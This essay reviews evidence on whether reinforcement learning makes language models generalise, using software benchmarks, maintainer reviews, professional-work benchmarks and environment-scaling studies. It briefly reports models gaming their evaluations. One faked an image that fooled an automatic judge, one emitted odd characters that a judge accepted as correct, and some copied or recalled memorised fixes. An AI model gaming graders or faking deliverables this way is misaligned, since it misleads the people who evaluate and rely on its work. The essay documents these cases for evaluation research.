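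SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for software engineering, falls between competitive programming and professional software work. It consists of 500 issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. The benchmark therefore tests working with existing code and imperfect specifications, but not writing maintainable code or working with other people. The tasks are also small. In a sample that the research nonprofit METR (2026) examined, the human developers' solutions changed about 17 lines on average.

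### Do software scores rise with contest ratings?

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports both kinds of score for a series of models. For contests, OpenAI simulated rounds from Codeforces, a website that ranks programmers by their results against one another, and used only rounds held after the models' training data ended. For software engineering it used SWE-bench Verified and HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 projects that involve several files and have no public tests. The last two columns give gains in percentage points:

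| Step | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | HackerRank Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 808 to 1258 | +8.1 | +10.0 |
| o1-preview to o1 | 1258 to 1673 | +8.6 | +3.0 |
| o1 to an early o3 | 1673 to 2724 | +22.8 | not reported |

GPT-4o's rating puts it in the 11th percentile of competitors, and o3's rating puts it in the 99.8th. Unlike GPT-4o, the other three are reasoning models, which learned through RL to reason at length. The paper concludes that better reasoning helps with real software tasks as well as contests.

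That may be true, but it's a claim about reasoning in general, and the comparison can't show that contest training produced the software gains. OpenAI doesn't disclose what each model trained on. According to the paper, o1-preview had no training in running code or editing files, which suggests that later models may have had some.

The size of the first gain is also uncertain. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 38.8% for GPT-4o and 41.3% for o1-preview, both with the Agentless harness, which is a gain of 2.5 points instead of 8.1. In the same list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores between 33.6% and 53.0% depending on the harness, so a gap of a few points between two models tested in different set-ups means little.

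OpenAI could have made a better comparison using o1-ioi, a version of o1 prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). OpenAI trained it further with RL on difficult programming problems, emphasizing C++ and the olympiad's submission format. It reached a Codeforces rating of 1807, compared with 1673 for o1. Because o1-ioi differs from o1 mainly in its contest training, its score on SWE-bench Verified would have indicated how much that training adds to software engineering ability, but the paper does not report one.

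Much of o1-ioi's success also came from a procedure with no equivalent in most jobs. OpenAI sampled many programs for each problem and used tests to choose among them. This raised the system's rating from 1807 to 2214, three times the gain from the extra RL. At the olympiad itself, the system could submit 50 programs per problem to an official grader, which professional developers don't have. It scored 213 points out of 600, an average result. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold.

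The later model o3 scored 396 with only 50 submissions and a much simpler rule for choosing them. When a fast solution is hard to verify, o3 often writes a slow but simple program for the same problem and checks that the two agree on small inputs, a strategy it learned in training. Such strategies seem to transfer fairly well between environments. But this one requires a simple program that is certain to give the right answer, and no such program exists for a task like designing a clear user interface.

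DeepSeek-R1 may be the closest thing to a contest-trained model with a published software score. Wei and colleagues list it at 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its pretrained model and was tested with the same harness. The 7.2-point gain is consistent with modest transfer from contests and mathematics to software repair, but it is only suggestive because R1 also went through other training that V3 did not.

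### Learning from eleven million changes

Wei and colleagues' experiment tested transfer in the opposite direction, from professional software work to other subjects. They copied 4.6 million repositories (projects with their full history) from the code-hosting site GitHub and assembled about 11 million merged pull requests, which are changes that developers proposed and the projects accepted. They left out every project that SWE-bench uses. For RL they selected changes that fixed a described bug, gave the model the description and the full text of the relevant files, and asked it to write the fix.

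They never ran the code. An answer in the wrong format earned −1, and any other answer earned its textual similarity to the fix that the developers had merged. The standard Python function they used calculates

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the total length of the two texts. If the model's fix has 80 characters, the developers' fix has 100 and 60 of them match, the reward is 120/180, or 0.67. A correct fix written in another way may get a low reward, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. On the other hand, tests reward any code that works, while this measure also favours code that looks like what the maintainers accepted. When they gave a reward only for an exact match, it stayed near zero throughout training, and the model learned less.

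Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was trained with GRPO for 1,600 steps, with 512 answers per step. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified when it wrote 500 candidate fixes per issue and one was chosen with the help of tests it also wrote. With 20 candidates, it solved 33.6%. The RL didn't include finding the right file or writing tests, so the model could evidently do some related tasks without training on them.

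In a simpler trial, the model received the right files and had one attempt at each issue. The original Llama fixed 5.4% of the issues and the RL-trained model fixed 34.8%. A large part of this gain could come from learning the required answer format, which 12.2% of the original's answers followed, compared with 95.6% after RL. Among correctly formatted answers, 44% of the original's fixed the issue, compared with 36% of the RL-trained model's, though the original may have managed the format mainly on easy issues.

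Wei and colleagues then tested the model on tasks outside software repair. The SFT model in this table learned from worked solutions to similar issues, mixed with general programming and conversation data. Scores are in per cent:

| Test | Original Llama | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (using code libraries), two versions | 28.4 and 29.1 | 25.7 and 24.3 | 28.4 and 29.1 |
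| CRUXEval, inferring a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict about format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient about format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The paper claims improvement in all five areas it tested, but the scores for using code libraries are identical before and after RL. In mathematics the gain is 10.5 points under strict scoring and 2.8 under lenient scoring. The large gains are on CRUXEval, where the model traces what a short program does, which is also how one finds a bug. The training clearly transferred to a closely related skill and not much elsewhere, though it did no damage.

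The paper also reports that SFT made the model worse on average, but this depends on how one mathematics test is scored. If the five areas count equally, SFT lost 1.3 points on average under strict scoring and gained 0.7 under lenient scoring. RL gained 3.8 points under lenient scoring, so it still improved the model more than SFT did.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared whether a model's code passed tests with whether a reviewer judged it ready to merge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' human developers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the developers' tests in 38% (±19 points) of attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none ready to merge.

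Four of those 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests did not detect. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took. A submission that nobody would merge can still save time, but the estimate is rough and excludes the time needed to read the submission and find its faults.

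Four is a very small sample, and METR's staff did not maintain the projects. In a larger comparison, METR recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and METR told them not to count missing tests against a change.

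Maintainers disagree with one another and with their past decisions, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between test score and acceptance rate from 35 percentage points to 24. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. According to one reading of METR's data, in Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, models succeed half the time on tasks that take humans 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, but only 8 minutes if it means maintainers would merge the change.

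The gap may be a failure of transfer, which METR gave a reason to expect in 2025. Training with automatic rewards should make models better at whatever a program can grade, and documentation and readability are hard to grade that way. But in METR's 2026 comparison, the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a change after review. METR doesn't claim that the models can't meet the maintainers' standards, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the faults.

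The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of mergeable changes hardly changed, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was in quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. These differences could come from transfer or from direct training on code quality, and outsiders can't tell which. It is also unclear whether acceptance is rising more slowly than test scores. METR estimates that acceptance gains 9.6 points less a year, with a standard error of 5.5, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 when METR includes only the models that led at their release.

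### When the benchmark is wrong

The test score, the other half of the comparison, has problems too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that were not in the issue, such as a particular function name, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Others tested extra features that the model had no reason to add.

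That share comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model can't pass those without inside knowledge, it can score at most about 84% without it. The best published score had reached 80.9%. Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the issue didn't mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled that parameter from a later version's release notes. OpenAI probed three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

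OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

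Unfair tests lower a model's score, while memorised fixes raise it. METR's maintainers found that tests also pass unwanted changes, which raises scores too. Some of these faults also affect METR's comparison. METR assumed that any change that failed the tests would also fail review. A check of failed changes on 27 issues found one exception, but OpenAI's audit suggests there could be more among the hardest problems, which would make the true gap smaller. However, a model that has memorised the original fix also has an advantage in review, since a maintainer once accepted that fix.

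### More code, fewer extra releases

Studies of working developers don't use benchmarks. In a randomized trial by METR in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had sped them up. According to Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, METR began a follow-up but judged its data too compromised for a reliable result, because many developers no longer agree to work without AI. If the people who gain most from the tools stay out of such a trial, it will underestimate the speed-up. Some posts cite an 18% speed-up from the follow-up, but Bowley says this is not what METR reported.

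Measures of output have risen substantially. He and colleagues (July 2026) reported pull requests at 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan describes their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

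The difference between 180% and 30% could arise even if the code were perfect. Suppose writing code takes up 36% of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and design, review and testing take as long as before. The time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. Bad code would add to the time for review and testing, so it may also explain part of the difference, but we can't tell how much from these totals.

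Epoch AI examined larger pieces of work: 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI merged into its public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. The project accepted all of these changes, which is a stricter standard than passing a set of tests. However, the time estimates come from AI models. People also chose the tasks and directed the work, so the results are evidence about developers using AI tools rather than models working alone.

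### Which training produced the improvement?

Progress in professional software work would not show that contest skill transfers to it, because laboratories now train models on software work directly. Qwen3-Coder-Next, for example, was trained on planted bugs. A model trained on both contests and software repair should improve at both, whether or not either kind of training helps with the other. Sutskever's critics therefore can't cite rising software scores as proof of good generalization. A gap between scores and usefulness also doesn't prove Sutskever's claim of bad generalization if the scores themselves are faulty.

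An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would make three copies of a model whose training data is published, then use RL to train one only on contest problems, another on software repair, and the third on something unrelated, such as logic puzzles, with the same amount of computation for each. The puzzle copy is a necessary control because almost any RL improves a raw model. Each copy would then write fixes for recent, unpublished issues. Maintainers who didn't know which copy had written a fix would review it, and the copy could revise it after their comments.

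Suppose 20% of the starting model's code changes are mergeable, and this rises to 40% after training on software repair, 26% after training on contests and 24% after training on puzzles. Contest training then gives a gain of 6 points, or 30% of the 20-point gain from software repair training. But puzzle training gives 4 points, so only 2 of the 6 points, or 10% of the gain from software repair training, depend on what contests have in common with software work.

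Detecting differences that small requires many reviews. With the 95 issues in METR's sample, the 6-point difference between 20% and 26% would have a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could easily explain it. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take nearly 400 issues for each version of the model, or about 1,600 reviews in all, and distinguishing contests from puzzles would take far more. Using tests as a first filter would save some of that work if someone had audited the tests.

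The same set-up could test Sutskever's comparison of two students. One copy of the model would train on 100 contest problems and another on 10,000, and reviewers would judge the software work of both. If he is right, the second copy's contest rating would keep rising long after its code changes had stopped getting easier to merge.

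## Paid work outside software

AI laboratories train models directly on software work, so progress there can't show transfer. Other paid work looks like a better test, because RL on mathematics and code came before RL on banking or interior design. Several groups now test models on such work. Their scores measure how well a model does a job, but don't show whether it learned the skill from training on that kind of work or on something else.

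### Four tests of real work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built with professionals from 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience. They wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quotation for a hospital supplier's client. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared unlabelled deliverables from a model and a person, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons.

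These judgements are noisy, since two experts agreed only 71% of the time. When more experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, 23% of the ratings favoured GPT-5. In about 3% of the ratings, experts called its work catastrophic, a label for errors such as a wrong diagnosis.

Nor does a win rate translate directly into time saved, because somebody has to check the work. If an expert tries the model once and redoes whatever is not good enough, the expected time is

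$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the time for review, $w$ the win rate and $H$ the expert's time without the model. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts and had a win rate of 39%, but this procedure was only 1.12 times as fast as an expert alone. Those figures imply that review takes about 27% of the time needed to do the task. With the same review time and a win rate of 74%, the procedure would be 1.8 times as fast.

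*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects, mostly from Upwork, including animated advertisements, floor plans and video games. On average, a project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633. Three judges decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. When the benchmark launched, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, and 18% of deliverables had corrupted files.

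The judges agreed 94.4% of the time. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree 95% of the time, so this is little evidence that they can recognise good work. Mazeika and colleagues audited every deliverable marked as a success, so they could catch bad work that the judges had accepted, but the judges may still have rejected some good work.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The paper comes from Mercor, which also sells training data and RL environments. Professionals spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 client projects, which produced an average of 166 files per project. They then wrote 480 tasks for an agent to do with those files, such as updating a valuation. Each task takes a professional one or two hours. A language model checks the agent's result against about four criteria,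 and the agent passes only if the result meets all of them. This judge matched human labels on 98.5% of criteria. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, 24.0%.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests work on a desktop computer. In one of its 108 tasks, the agent files an expense claim using receipts from an email account, charges from a bank's website and an employee number from an old report. A new email may change the task halfway through. The median task takes a person 1.6 hours. Programs check the final state of the computer at an average of 27 checkpoints. A language model judges what programs can't, and its judgments account for 11.5% of the score. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks.

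| Test | What the score counts | At launch | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Wins or ties against an expert | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects a client would accept | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Tasks with every criterion met | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
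| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks completed in full | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026) | 21.2% (Qwen-CUA-Max, August 2026) |

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the later scores for GDPval and APEX-Agents. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) gives the later score for OSWorld 2.0, which exceeds the launch score by less than one task. The ranking service Artificial Analysis (2026) ran newer models on GDPval tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its version of the test compares models with one another and not with experts, so its results can't be used to update the 74% figure.

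Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose the most in relative terms, from six projects to 38. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the later score, while Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the rise to July and gives a figure of 16.1%. Better models were not the only cause of the rise. The original agents had one hour per project, while the new ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%.

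### Why the scores are so far apart

In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. All three tests cover skilled work at a computer, and GDPval and APEX-Agents overlap in finance and law.

One reason is that a GDPval prompt contains or points to everything the task needs, whereas in APEX-Agents the model has to find the relevant files among half-finished documents and other clients' papers. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find the data or how to approach the problem. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes the contrast between the two benchmarks as one between the quality of a finished product and sustained execution.

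The tasks in APEX-Agents are also harder by design. Their writers could test them on leading models and revise them in response, so a score of 30% doesn't mean a model can do 30% of a banker's ordinary tasks. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how unrepresentative this made the tasks.

A freelance project offers more chances for a fatal mistake than a single document does. One project asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each of those six parts right, independently of the others, it would deliver an acceptable project 26% of the time. Most of the projects also involve images, video or sound, which models handle less well than text. Agents on a Linux desktop lacked Photoshop and Fusion 360, two standard design programs, so they may have failed some projects they could otherwise have completed.

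Partial credit makes the largest difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for that model on OSWorld 2.0 in September 2026, which is the average share of credit earned. The 20.6% from June is the share of tasks that Opus 4.8 completed in full. With partial credit, the same Opus 4.8 runs scored 54.8%, so the change of measure accounts for 34 of the 52 points between the two figures.

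The other 18 points come partly from progress and partly from a change of test, because OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access. On that version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. Astra therefore improved on its predecessor by 7 points.

On the tasks it failed to finish, Opus 4.8 earned 43% of the credit, calculated from the two June figures as (54.8 − 20.6)/(100 − 20.6). The same calculation gives 20% for Gemini 3 Flash on APEX-Agents, where the average share of criteria met was 39.5%. Whether partial work has any value depends on the task. A half-finished expense claim is worth little, but a contract review that covers three clauses out of four could save a lawyer some time.

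The same measure on the same tasks can give different results in different set-ups. The official OSWorld 2.0 results come mainly from agents that click and type on the screen, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that can also run commands directly. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports APEX-Agents results at each model's default reasoning effort and warns against comparing them with the public leaderboard, which uses the maximum. Better instructions, without any training, raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by 5 points and removed black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs. A gain of that size between two published scores therefore need not be due to training.

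Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the older OSWorld, where tasks take about two minutes, so it can evidently operate a desktop. On the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. A model trained to repair software gets plenty of practice at running tests and fixing what fails. If that habit transferred fully to expense claims, agents would probably have checked their work more, although an expense claim has no failing test to prompt them.

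### Do scores in different jobs rise together?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Such an index is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. That pattern alone doesn't show transfer, because a common cause could raise all the scores, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age.

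Vidgen and colleagues publish separate scores for banking, consulting and law, which allow a small check of how closely jobs move together. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores in two jobs rise in perfect proportion, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The second column uses all eight models that they tested, and the third leaves out the two open ones, which scored below 5% overall:

| Pair of jobs | Correlation, eight models | Correlation, six stronger models |
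|---|---|---|
| Banking and consulting | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Consulting and law | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Banking and law | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Much of the apparent agreement between jobs therefore comes from the gap between weak and strong models. Among the strong models, banking scores did not predict law scores. With only six models and a margin of error of about five points on each score, the true correlations could be much higher. But the check shows that mixing weak and strong models can easily produce a high correlation.

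Changes from one model to its successor are uneven too. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the score rose by 10.4 points in consulting and 3.6 in law, and stayed at 27.3% in banking. OpenAI lists these scores for two later models:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reading printed string-quartet music (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
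| OpenAI's data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| OpenAI's design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

The last row combines many benchmarks, and it hardly moved while the music score quadrupled, so a general improvement in reasoning probably doesn't explain the music result. Better vision or training on sheet music seems more likely.

METR compares progress across domains by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This puts tests with different scoring scales into a common unit. Similar growth in several domains would not show what caused it, and the unit makes sense only where longer tasks are harder for models. On GDPval, win rates do fall as tasks get longer. On OSWorld 2.0, among agents with results reported by task length, the best completed 20 to 24% of tasks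 under 45 minutes and none over 163 minutes.

On the Remote Labor Index, models succeed about as often, or slightly more often, on jobs that took freelancers longer. The Center for AI Safety concludes that the test has no meaningful time horizon. Models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly. So the time horizon METR measures on software tasks can't simply be applied to a mix of freelance jobs.

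### Transfer, direct training or better pretraining

If models are getting better at many jobs at once, there are at least three possible causes. RL on mathematics and code may transfer to those jobs, laboratories may be training on all of them, or better pretraining may be improving everything while RL adds about as much as before.

The best hint of transfer in these tests comes from older results on GDPval, where win rates were 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. The largest jump came with the move to reasoning models, at a time when RL concentrated on mathematics and code. But undisclosed training is a problem here too, since the reasoning models may also have been trained to use tools and produce files.

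Direct training is better documented for recent models. OpenAI says Astra had "targeted training for professional environments". Barber and Denain found that demand for environments that imitate office work was growing fast, with tasks such as filing expense reports and looking up company growth rates in a copy of a Bloomberg terminal. They give typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Developers could also train on APEX-Agents itself, because Mercor has published all 480 tasks with reference answers. That would be harder with the Remote Labor Index, because 230 of its 240 projects are private.

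Direct training on freelance projects would be harder, because a laboratory needs an automatic judge to assign the reward. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges on earlier models. On GPT-5.5, the automatic judge accepted 17.9% of projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have seen that it was crude. RL with a judge like this could teach a model to make convincing fakes.

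OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, RL and alignment together, without saying how much each contributed. A published score for the finished model measures only their combined effect.

An experiment could. Researchers would take an older and a newer pretrained model and give both the same brief SFT, so that they can use the tools. They would then apply RL to copies of the newer one, each with different tasks but the same amount of computation, and test every version on law. With invented pass rates, the result might look like this:

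| Version | Legal tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Older model, no RL | 8% |
| Newer model, no RL | 14% |
| Newer model, RL on mathematics and code | 17% |
| Newer model, RL on banking tasks | 20% |
| Newer model, RL on other legal tasks | 32% |

Here pretraining adds 6 points and transfer from mathematics and code adds 3. Training on banking work adds 6 points, a third of the 18 that training directly on legal work adds. Some of those 6 points would come from practice with the file system and the document editor, which bankers and lawyers both use. Training another copy of the model on simple clerical chores with the same tools would show how many.

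APEX-Agents would suit such an experiment because its three professions share most of their tools and have 160 tasks each. With so few tasks, though, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Existing before-and-after comparisons are narrower. In *RL turns smart models into useful products*, the blogger tmychow trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to fill in financial figures while someone types a memo. A few hours of RL on one graphics processor raised its accuracy from 43% to 93%, above GPT-4.1's 80%. tmychow held out some companies, periods and types of figure for the test, but didn't test the model on any other job. During training, the model also learned to fill its turns with odd characters, which could produce an empty response that the judge accepted as correct.

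Mehta and colleagues came closer to measuring transfer between occupations by testing their customer-support agent on Toolathlon, but they don't report scores before and after training for each kind of work in the benchmark. Hu and colleagues tested finance-trained models on law and medicine, but only with benchmark questions. None of these comparisons measures how much RL on one occupation's work improves the work a model delivers in another.

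## Whether training on many tasks produces general ability

Most of the experiments described so far trained a model on one subject or in a handful of environments, and found that the gains shrank outside the training distribution. Some developers hypothesize that transfer is weak because RL has covered too few kinds of task, and that once training is broad enough, models will do well even on kinds of work they were never trained on.

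The idea that training on many tasks produces general ability combines the modest claim that transfer grows with the number of different training environments and the bolder claim that it eventually grows enough to make separate training for each kind of work unnecessary. Suppose training on 100 environments raises success in unfamiliar ones from 20% to 25%, and training on 10,000 raises it to 35%. The modest claim would then be true, but a developer who needs 80% success at bookkeeping would still have to train on bookkeeping.

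### The GPT-2 analogy

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for the hypothesis in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compares RL today with pretraining at the time of OpenAI's GPT-1. That model was trained on about a billion words of literary text, much of it fan fiction as he remembers it, and getting better at such text did not help much with other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad collection of web pages and began to generalize. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices, which it continued by doing a rough linear regression, something it had never seen before.

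He thinks RL is on the same path, from mathematics competitions to code and now to many other tasks. On this view, an environment that imitates Slack is mainly there to add variety, as one more web page did for GPT-2, rather than to teach the model Slack.

The step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 doesn't show how much variety in the training data helped, because GPT-2 was also more than ten times the size of GPT-1 and learned from much more text. GPT-2's new abilities were also weak, and Amodei himself describes its regression as "not great". If RL is now repeating that step, we should expect the first signs of generality but not yet an agent that can take over an unfamiliar job.

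Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, make a similar argument from a later model, GPT-3, which could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt and sometimes did better than models fine-tuned for that task. They expect RL across thousands of varied environments to produce agents that adapt to new tasks as quickly. They write for Mechanize, which sells RL environments and would profit if laboratories agreed.

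Barnett and colleagues base their estimate on DeepSeek-R1, which trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, those would take a person 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break. Multiplying the RL computation by 1,000 would bring it close to the computation used to pretrain a leading model. If tasks were repeated as often as before, this would require about 6,000 years of tasks, which Barnett and colleagues round to 10,000. The calculation estimates how much material a developer would need to use that much computation on RL, but it gives no reason to think that training at that scale would produce general ability.

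To get so many tasks, Barnett and colleagues propose replication training, in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The new program can be checked against the original, so nobody has to write a model solution. Training would start with simple encryption tools and move on to websites, professional software and games. They expect the model to learn to read instructions closely, notice its own mistakes and keep up the quality of its work over a project that would take a person months.

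They also concede that good tests would still take substantial engineering and that exact copying is rare in ordinary software work. They doubt that replication alone would lead to full automation, because a model trained this way might still be poor at management or at planning outside software. Even with a million replicated programs, every task would come with a precise specification, which most paid work lacks.

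### What different tasks have in common

Training on varied tasks can help an agent generalise because it reinforces habits that work across tasks more than details specific to one. Suppose an agent trains in one accounting program, where it learns to check its totals and that the export command is in the third menu. Both raise its reward, so training may strengthen both equally. If the same number of attempts is spread over 1,000 programs, training favours checking totals, because that helps in every program while knowing the menu position helps in only one.

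How much general ability comes from training on many tasks depends on how much the tasks share. In pretraining, even a recipe and a court judgment share grammar, many words and much background knowledge about people and objects, and the model's task is always to predict the next token. Two RL environments can differ in their commands, displays and standard of success, and may share only working habits such as reading the instructions and planning ahead. But RL starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned that "export" and "save as" do similar things. Two environments may therefore have more in common for a language model than for an agent trained from scratch.

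Some tasks also reward conflicting habits, so adding an environment to the training set doesn't automatically make a model more general. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model in one of six social environments and testing it in all six. Transfer was clearest between environments with a similar structure. For example, training on either of two games about dividing up items helped with the other. But training on the calendar environment lowered the average score in the other five, with large drops in the Craigslist and job-interview environments.

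Variety is also harder to get when somebody has to choose every task. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories focus heavily on work that is valuable and quantifiable. A collection of 1,000 environments chosen that way could consist mostly of clerical computer work, and would be a much less varied sample of human activity than the web.

### Transfer against the number of environments

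Several groups have measured how transfer changes as they add training environments. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments by hand, each a program that generates unlimited problems of one type, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an integral. They trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these environments and tested them on 50 others. Every model did better on those 50 when it was trained on more environments. Since even a single environment can generate unlimited problems, the amount of data can't explain the difference.

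They then trained one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on all 400 environments. Its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points, a modest gain for so many environments. A copy that continued its original RL training with over three times the computation gained 0.49 points. But that copy had already learned most of what it could from its 136,000 problems, so training on almost any new material might have raised scores more. The new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model, which separately improved results.

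Among studies of agents, *Agent-World* (2026), by researchers at Renmin University of China and ByteDance, varies the number of training environments over the widest range. As that number increased in steps from 0 to 1,978, the average score on four sets of tool-use tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came by 500 environments, with smaller gains after that.

Half of the total gain comes from one of the four sets, a web-search test on which the score rose from 7% to 47%. The size of the gain also depends on which four sets were chosen. In the same paper's main results, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 4.4% on tasks in GitHub and 3.6% on tasks in the note-taking program Notion, while the Qwen model it started from scored 0% on both. Both models scored 4% on browser tasks. Part of the early gain may also come from SFT, because the models learned from 40,000 worked examples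 before RL, but the curve's starting score matches the original Qwen model's.

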